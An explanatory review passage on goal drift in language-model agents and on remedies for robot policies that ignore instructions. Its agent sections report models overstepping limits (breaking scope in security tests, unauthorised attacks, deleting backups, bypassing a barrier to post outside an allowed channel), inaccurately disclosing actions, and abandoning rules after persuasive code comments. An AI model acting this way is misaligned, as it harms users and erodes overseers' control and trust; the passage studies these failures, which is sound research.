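Unlike a robot policy, a language-model agent has no input reserved for its instruction. It consists of a language model, which predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and a program that carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the text. The operator usually writes the goal in the system prompt, at the start of that text. The user's messages, the contents of files and the agent's earlier replies follow in the same text.

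For a language-model agent, π(a | s, g) becomes π(a | h), where h is all the text so far and the goal is one passage in it. Markers in the text show which parts come from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages (the instruction hierarchy). But the network has no separate input for the goal, so instructions in an email or a comment in a file can lead the agent away from it.

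Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its original goal "goal drift". *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching for facts about a film after it has found the actress it needed.

### A fund manager under pressure

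In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated stock-trading task. The agent manages a fictional firm's portfolio, one quarter at a time. Its system prompt gives it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one of these goals, so the agent's purchases show which one it is pursuing.

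The experimenters then added pressure towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read about rivals' higher profits or get emails from unhappy pension funds, but none of these messages told it to change its goal.

Drift through actions is the fall in φ, the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks serving its assigned goal:

drift through actions = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure)

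If pressure lowers this share from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. A rise in the share counts as zero drift. Drift through inaction applies when the agent has to change goals midway. It measures how much more of the agent's portfolio is still in the old goal's stocks at the end than in a run without the change.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so their results describe an earlier generation of models. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other goal.

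Even with this stronger prompt, agents drifted when the system prompt told them to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs. Drift through inaction was consistently larger, because agents often stopped buying the wrong stocks but kept those they already held, even though the prompt told them to sell.

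### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer models did much better in the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, a March preprint, put eight models through 30 steps of pressure against the profit goal, with ten random seeds each. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o-mini drifted. Their score looks at the agent's current investments:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

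For a fully invested agent, this is simply the share of its money in the wrong stocks.

They then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps and let each of the other models continue it for ten more. The system prompt still asked for profit, but the context also contained a long record of investments that went against that goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had drifted under direct pressure, generally moved even further from the goal, so the stocks they inherited can't fully explain their drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the models continued the same run, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

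In another experiment, similar to switching a robot's instruction mid-task, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal and changed nothing else. Menon and colleagues also tested the instruction hierarchy directly by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt and lower emissions as the goal in the user message. In the table, "thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

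| Model | Followed the system prompt over the user | Recovered from inherited drift | Adopted the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Always | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Third best | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | More often than the standard version | Not reliably | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Rarely | Not reliably | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Rarely | Not reliably | Yes |
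| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Rarely | No | Yes |

How well a model followed the system prompt was therefore a poor predictor of its other results. Qwen3-235B came third on the hierarchy test but failed the other two, while the Gemini models usually followed the user over the system prompt but adopted the rewritten goal immediately. A model can rank two explicit instructions correctly and still continue a pattern that contradicts the higher-priority one.

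Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, and the pressure was towards treating the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. (Drift in this task meant treating patients by need, so a high score was not necessarily bad conduct.)

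### Does the instruction fade in a long text?

One explanation for drift is that an instruction loses influence as text accumulates after it. Arike and colleagues tested whether the amount of text alone causes drift. They replaced the temporary profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, which removed the record of profit-seeking. Drift was much lower in almost every comparison, so the amount of text alone explains little of it.

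Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Agents drifted more when the text contained more of these strings, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

In long sessions, some agents increasingly break prohibitions while still following requirements. In the April preprint *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents read a file of formatting rules early in a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4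 31B obeyed both rules almost perfectly. This may be because a reply with the incident number gives the agent an example to copy, while the absence of bullet points is less noticeable.

In Gamage's experiment, failures increased with the number of tokens in the added text. But in the two models also tested with neutral filler of similar length, the content of the added text accounted for 62% to 100% of its effect.

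In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a July post about an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. "Remembering" here may mean both recalling an instruction and following it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), an October preprint, points out that a model may recall a constraint correctly and still break it. This resembles the robot policies in which a probe could read the named object but the arm went elsewhere.

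### When another aim outweighs the instruction

An agent may also depart from an instruction because training gave it a conflicting aim. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues looked for this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (preprint, March 2026). They gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and placed comments in the code that argued for the opposite. In a second set of runs, they swapped the values that the rule and the comments favoured.

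The agents drifted more in one direction than the other, which suggests that they were not merely losing track of the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the rule that favoured speed in none of its runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task, but it largely kept the rule that favoured security. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and hardly at all away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse, so the direction depends on the model.

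These results are the best evidence here for a competing learned aim, but Saebo and colleagues describe their causal analysis as limited. The arguments in one direction may have been more persuasive than those in the other. Some comments also claimed legal authority, so an agent could reasonably have taken them as a newer instruction.

The competing aim can also be the task itself. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a September pilot study from a security firm, gave agents 30 authorised security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated limit. For example, an agent might have to find information without changing any records, when only a change would reveal it. The right response was to leave the task unfinished.

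| Model | Completed the task when there was no limit | Stayed within the limit when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

The other three models fell between these extremes. Together, the eight models broke the limit in about 39% of 1,440 runs. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the language model that judged most of the runs wrongly flagged some of them. Trinity's high score may partly reflect a lack of skill, since an agent that makes little progress seldom reaches the limit.

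The limits influenced the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of tasks without a limit but 9.4% with one. In 46 runs, agents obtained the answer through a forbidden action but did not submit it. Caldwell and colleagues report that, after breaking a limit, agents often recognised that they had gone too far and looked for a permitted route instead.

Accounts of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra describe a similar conflict. OpenAI shelved the model's October release after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that it went ahead without permission only "occasionally". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra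 launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI finds it difficult to get this persistence without the overreach. All three accounts rely on one Wall Street Journal report, and none gives a measured rate.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes noted that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It had not lost track of the instruction in those runs, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its action. The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised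 that it was in a simulation.

### When the instruction leaves room

Some apparent disobedience comes from unclear instructions. When Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini went from pursuing the goal imperfectly to pursuing it consistently. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a May 2026 preprint, Qu, Zhang and colleagues studied how agents handle ordinary requests. An overeager agent asked to tidy a folder, for example, might delete the only backup of some passwords along with obvious rubbish. In 76 paired scenarios, removing the prompt's passage about what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The agents could evidently respect a limit when the prompt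 stated it, but otherwise they relied on their learned preferences, which often favoured doing too much.

The size of this effect is uncertain, since it shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 in a broader set of scenarios. The software around the model had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs within Claude Code, a permissive coding tool, and in 1.1% within OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

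Unclear limits cannot explain most of the violations in ScopeBench. When the limits were stated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios but in 65.6% of Caldwell and colleagues' ScopeBench runs. The two studies used different tasks and detection methods, but the model also had less reason to overstep in Qu and colleagues' tasks, which always had a permitted solution. Rewriting ScopeBench's limits as a formal list of rules did not consistently change the violation rate. Still, five human reviewers all agreed on only 68 of 100 runs, so the boundary was not always obvious.

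An agent can also encounter a second instruction during a long task. OpenAI's internal model was told to post its results only in a company chat. The public project it was working on asked contributors to submit their results to the project, and the model did so, working around a technical barrier to do it. The user's instruction was clear, so ambiguity is a poor explanation. The case fits better with later text outweighing earlier text, and perhaps also with a strong tendency to finish tasks.

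### How far the likeness to robots goes

In robot data, the goal input becomes redundant once the arm's position reveals the task. A long transcript can make the system prompt redundant in the same way, because 15 quarters of buying for profit reveal the goal about as well as the prompt does. If agents in the training transcripts mostly continue as they began, training would barely penalise a model for copying its past actions instead of following the prompt. None of these studies checked whether training data has this pattern, so this explanation is a conjecture.

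The language models' behaviour resembles the robot's fairly closely. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the experimenters rewrote the system prompt, much as π0.5 carried on to the first bowl. Replacing the models' earlier actions with filler removed most of the drift. Similarly, returning the robot's arm to its initial pose made the robot respond to its instruction again.

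But redundancy can't explain GPT-5 mini's drift towards security. The model followed the rule at first, so both its prompt and the record of its earlier actions favoured compliance, yet it later abandoned the rule. The comments in the code and the model's learned values must have outweighed both. A robot's camera image may suggest a familiar task, but unlike those comments, it doesn't contain arguments for changing the goal.

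Language models also neglect their goal less completely than robots do. A robot trained on scenes that each had one task could do nearly as well with no instruction, but a trading agent without its prompt could not know whether to seek profit or lower emissions. Most of the newer models kept to their goal through 30 steps of pressure. Developers also train language models on conflicts between instructions, which ordinary robot demonstrations lack, so training penalises at least some kinds of neglect.

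Language models can also restate the goal to themselves before acting. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the rewritten goal when it reasoned first and failed to adopt it when it did not reason. Restating the goal is not a dependable safeguard, however. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it effectively.

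## What makes agents obey their goal input?

If a robot ignores its instruction because it could infer the task from the scene during training, the most direct remedy is to record several tasks in every scene. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental long-term solution, but they note that re-recording or relabelling existing collections is expensive and that a policy can learn local shortcuts even from broader data. Developers have therefore also tried inventing the missing tasks, changing the training objective, and correcting the robot's actions while it runs.

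### Adding instructions that nobody gave

Glossop and colleagues developed a method called CAST (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories), which takes existing recordings and adds things the robot could have done instead. For navigation it works as follows:

1. A program cuts each recorded drive wherever the robot's heading changes sharply and gives each piece a short command, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
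2. A vision-language model writes instructions that describe the whole drive, then discards any that don't fit the sequence of short commands.
3. At each cut, the model proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed from there, along with a matching short command. If the robot drove straight down a walkway, the model might propose "turn right at the orange table" and "turn right".
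4. A small policy that has learned only the short commands works out the next eight movements for "turn right" from the camera image at that point.
5. The new instruction and movements join the dataset as an alternative ending, and a VLA trains on the original and alternative endings together.

The small policy can turn right without hitting anything but doesn't need to recognise an orange table. The vision-language model recognises the table but steers poorly.

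Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on mutual information. Let ℓ be the full instruction, a the movement, c the short command and o the image. The instruction determines the movement and the movement determines the command, so the command can't reveal more about the instruction than the movement does:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ I(c; ℓ | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

If an image has only one ending, both terms on the right are zero. If CAST adds two alternatives, so that "left", "right" and "forward" are equally common after this image, H(c | o) rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Each instruction still goes with a single command, so the other term stays zero. The instruction now carries at least 1.58 bits about the movement, and ignoring it adds at least that much to a policy's training loss.

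Glossop and colleagues describe the link between CAST and these quantities as heuristic. The bound also does not depend on whether the instructions are correct, since swapping "left" and "right" throughout the dataset would leave it unchanged. Eleven people judged 440 labels and rated about 60% of the descriptions of real drives and 70% of the alternatives as correct. Most errors were about how the movement related to the surroundings. For example, some alternative endings would probably have led to a collision.

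Even with these errors, training on the alternatives helped. On a real robot given 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen and a park, success was 27% higher than for an identical VLA trained without them. The 27% is presumably in percentage points, since Glossop and colleagues also say that success roughly doubled. The VLA trained without the alternatives did best with instructions such as "move between the rows of chairs", which a robot can follow just by avoiding collisions. On a robot arm, CAST doubled the success rate when there were other objects on the table but made little difference when there weren't, as one would expect if the gain came from using the instruction.

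CAST does not generate new images, so the policy gets no training in the positions that the alternative endings lead to. This may be why the robot often failed to return to its task after a person walked in front of it. In a hallway test, such interruptions cut the success rate from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night. Glossop and colleagues suggest that another reason may be that the robot makes only four decisions per second.

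### Choosing where to add them

A robot arm passes through too many states for anyone to add every alternative instruction to each one. Chen and colleagues' method, ReSteer, therefore targets the states where the policy responds least to the instruction. It estimates the mutual information between instruction and action at many states, then samples states at random, favouring those with low values, because a policy can't be obeying its instruction where the value is very low.

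For each chosen state, ReSteer searches the recordings of another task for the state at the same stage (before the grasp, while carrying or while placing) that the arm can reach with the shortest movement. The arm moves there and continues with the other task. The training data then contain the same state with two instructions and two different actions, which almost never happens in ordinary demonstrations. In the experiments with two identical bowls, recordings in which the instruction changed midway served the same purpose.

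Chen and colleagues compared this selection with an equally large random sample of movements. Selecting states by mutual information improved switching much more consistently than random sampling did. They also built a CAST-like version that kept only the first few movements of each switch. It helped, but less than complete recordings did, so a robot also seems to need examples of what to do after it changes direction.

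In simulation, ReSteer raised π0.5's success rate at switching tasks from 40% to about 50%. In a real kitchen, Chen and colleagues report a rise from 33% to 73%. The individual switches they list average 40% before and 84% after, but the improvement is large either way.

### Changing what training rewards

Lian and colleagues keep the existing recordings and change the loss. Their method, LangForce, rewards actions from which an observer could tell what the instruction was. With v for the image, the quantity they want to increase is the log-likelihood ratio

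log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side compares the probability of an action with and without the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. If the image alone makes "bottle" 50% likely and the action makes it certain, the log-ratio is 1 bit. If the image alone makes "bottle" 95% likely, the log-ratio is at most 0.07 bits.

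To estimate both probabilities, LangForce runs the same vision-language model in two branches. It adds 64 tokens, called latent action queries, and the part of the network that generates actions receives only these. Each token can take in information only from tokens that come before it, so their position in the sequence determines what the queries can use:

- Vision-only branch: image, queries, instruction. The queries can use the image but not the instruction.
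- Full branch: image, instruction, queries. The queries can use both.

Training minimises 0.7 times the action loss of the full branch, plus 0.3 times that of the vision-only branch, minus 0.1 times the log-likelihood ratio. The robot uses only the full branch when it runs, so the method doesn't slow it down.

The ratio in the actual loss differs from the one in the formula. It replaces the action with the queries from the vision-only branch, which contain nothing about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The loss also treats log p(ℓ | v) as a constant, so this part of it only trains the network to predict the instruction from the image and those queries. The formula therefore explains the motivation for LangForce better than why it works.

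It does seem to work, at least by ordinary success rates:

| Test | Without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real arm, four vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real arm, block of a new colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Adding the queries without the two branches raised the SimplerEnv score only to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new way of training. But none of these tests is a swap test that scores pursuit and completion separately. The vegetable test comes closest, because the training data showed all four vegetables in the same scene. Even there, the success rates don't show whether the robot chose the right vegetable more often or just dropped fewer.

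Xu and colleagues instead split the policy into two parts that they train one after the other:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The prior, π_p, gives the probability of each action from the image alone. The likelihood, L, measures how well each action fits the instruction. Suppose the image makes reaching for the bowl 90% likely and reaching for the bottle 10% likely, and the instruction is "fetch the bottle". If L is 0.05 for the bowl and 0.95 for the bottle, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.045 for the bowl and 0.095 for the bottle. The robot therefore reaches for the bottle with probability 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68%.

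Xu and colleagues first train the prior without any instructions, then freeze it and train the language part on the other half of the data. They reason that the frozen prior has already learned what can be predicted from the image, so the second stage can lower the loss further only by using the instruction. The method can't work if the image determines the instruction, because the instruction then adds no information that could lower the loss.

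Their results fit this limit. On LIBERO, where the scene almost completely determines the task, their policy succeeded in 10% of trials after they swapped the instruction, compared with 0% to 1% for three other VLAs. A policy that could do only one of the ten swapped tasks would also score 10%. Xu and colleagues blame the small variety of instructions in the training data. On their own pick-and-place data, with randomly selected objects, their policy succeeded in 84% of trials and π0.5 in 48%. Better grasping explains part of that gap. Their policy uses a separate pretrained model to propose grasps, while π0.5 failed mostly by misaligning its gripper.

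### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Another approach leaves the trained policy alone and exaggerates its response to the instruction. *Counterfactual action guidance*, the method from *When Vision Overrides Language*, computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then moves further in the direction of the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

One way to derive this starts from the same factorization, in which the policy is proportional to p(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a). Raising the language term to the power ω makes the instruction count for more. Since p(ℓ | v, a) is proportional to p(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v), the result is proportional to

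p(a | v)^(1−ω) × p(a | v, ℓ)^ω

If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, centred on a_uncond and a_cond, the result is a bell curve centred on (1 − ω)a_uncond + ωa_cond, which is the guidance formula. Real policies don't satisfy this assumption exactly, and *When Vision Overrides Language* calls the formula a heuristic.

Take an invented case in which −1 means moving left towards the bowl and +1 means moving right towards the bottle. Without an instruction, the robot's action is −1. With "fetch the bottle", it is −0.6, so the instruction has some effect but the robot still goes left. With ω = 3,

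a = −1 + 3 × (−0.6 − (−1)) = −1 + 1.2 = +0.2

and the robot goes right. If the instruction had changed the action only to −0.99, ω = 3 would give −0.97. If it had changed nothing, no value of ω would help.

Guidance also amplifies any part of the difference that is unrelated to the right object. If the instruction happens to raise the arm by 1 cm, ω = 3 raises it by 3 cm. This is probably why strong guidance made movements less accurate in the experiments. These experiments used ω = 1.5 for most models and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the image.

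The action without an instruction can come from the same VLA with an empty instruction, which needs no further training, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. These are π0.5's averages on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that swaps instructions in LIBERO's scenes:

| π0.5 | No guidance | Same VLA, empty instruction | Separate vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the named object | 30.8% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
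| Completed the instructed task | 13.2% | 16.8% | 21.7% |
| Touched the original object | 65.6% | 59.8% | 52.2% |
| Completed the original task | 60.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |

Guidance raised the grounding rate by 9.7 percentage points without training and by 15.5 points with a separate vision-only policy. The vision-only policy probably does better because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input for the VLA.

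With the vision-only policy, the last row fell by 24.7 points, while completion of the instructed task rose by only 8.5. So guidance often stopped the robot from doing the wrong task without getting it to finish the right one. OpenVLA-OFT gained very little. With the vision-only policy, the share of trials in which it touched the named object rose from 4.7% to 11.3%, and the share in which it completed the instructed task rose from 0.4% to 2.1%.

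Image generators use a similar kind of guidance, and their developers usually prepare for it by leaving the text out of some training examples. After this kind of training, π0.5 touched the named object in only 9.5% of trials on one suite even with guidance, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model without guidance. Training on some examples without instructions apparently made the model rely on instructions even less.

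On a real robot arm, guidance with the vision-only policy raised the rate of going for the named object by 9.4 percentage points on average and the success rate by 17.2. But some habits hardly changed. When told to pick up the left cup, the arm still went for the middle one in seven of ten trials, compared with eight without guidance.

### When the instruction itself leads to the wrong place

Amplifying the instruction helps only if its overall effect moves the agent towards the goal. In the masking experiments of *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the instruction drew π0.5's arm towards the object's current position through its effect on the image tokens, but towards the object's old position through its direct effect on the action tokens.

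Suppose the bottle used to stand on the left (−1) and now stands on the right (+1), and that the arm would stay at 0 without an instruction. The route through the image contributes +0.3 and the direct route −0.5. If the effects simply add up, the action is −0.2. Counterfactual action guidance with ω = 3 triples this to −0.6, moving the arm further toward the wrong side.

*Pathway-separated guidance*, the remedy in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, measures the two effects separately. Let v be the direction in which π0.5 next refines its plan. At each refinement, the method computes v normally and then again with each route masked:

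- v_g = v − v(the main camera's image tokens cannot read the object names)
- v_d = v − v(action tokens cannot read the instruction)
- new v = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here a sets how strongly to amplify the route through the image, and b sets how strongly to suppress the direct route. The experimenters set b to 1, which removes the whole direct effect. In the example, b = 1 and a = 2 give −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = +0.9, so the arm goes to the bottle.

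In LIBERO scenes where the named object had swapped places with another, the method raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the named object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its task completion rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. It needs no training and no outside information about where the object is.

It does need a policy that can already locate the named object and in which the two routes do different jobs. π0 showed no sign of locating the named object. The instruction stayed the same in this test, so the result shows that π0.5 got better at finding the named object, but not that it would switch to another object on request. Removing the direct route could also hurt performance in tasks where that route carries information the robot needs, such as how to handle the object.

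### What each remedy requires

Guidance amplifies the agent's response to the instruction, so it works only if the agent still responds. The transmission ratio, the share of the necessary change of direction that appears in the next actions, gives a rough idea of how much response is enough. If the action without an instruction is the same as under the old instruction, guidance multiplies the ratio by ω. For π0.5 on the two-bowl tasks, the ratio was 0.42 ten steps into an episode, so ω ≈ 2.4 would restore the full change of direction. Ten steps later the ratio was 0.01, and ω would have to be about 100, which would also amplify every random difference between the predictions with and without the instruction. Guidance might therefore redirect that robot early in the movement, but not once its actions barely respond to a new instruction.

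Training on new data can make an agent respond to a goal input it previously ignored, but each new instruction must be paired with the right action. CAST gets these actions from a simpler policy and ReSteer gets them from recordings of the other task, so both depend on skills that already exist. Minimax-regret training, which concentrates on levels where an agent loses the most reward, similarly depends on having levels where different goals require different actions.

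A new training objective can't fully replace such data. LangForce's ratio rewards actions that reveal the instruction, but the actions of the crossed-wire robot, which always brings the wrong object, would reveal it just as well. If a scene's recordings show only one task, the policy has to learn from other scenes or from pretraining how to respond correctly to other instructions.

The remedies can also be combined. *When Vision Overrides Language* also tested guidance on π0.5 in the four real-arm tasks with varying numbers of extra demonstrations:

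| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

All eight successes without demonstrations came from one task, putting a cup on a plate. The other three tasks had no successes with or without guidance, probably because the robot lacked either the skill or any usable response to the instruction.

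Making agents more obedient has so far done little harm to their performance on ordinary tasks. LangForce raised success on LIBERO Goal from 97.4% to 99.4%, and Xu and colleagues' policy did as well as other VLAs on the original LIBERO Object tasks. In four of the real-arm scenes, π0.5 completed its main training task in 34 of 40 trials without guidance and 36 of 40 with it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that pathway-separated guidance largely preserved performance on the original tasks. With ReSteer, success on single tasks in the real kitchen fell from 90% to 85%, but there were so few trials that this could be chance. Guidance does take more computation. With it, π0.5 took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80 to plan the next 15 steps, and the separate vision-only policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

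Success on the instructed task remains far below these ordinary rates. Even with the better form of guidance, π0.5 failed about four in five LIBERO-CF tasks. It touched the named object more than twice as often as it completed the task, so many of the failures came after it had found the right object.
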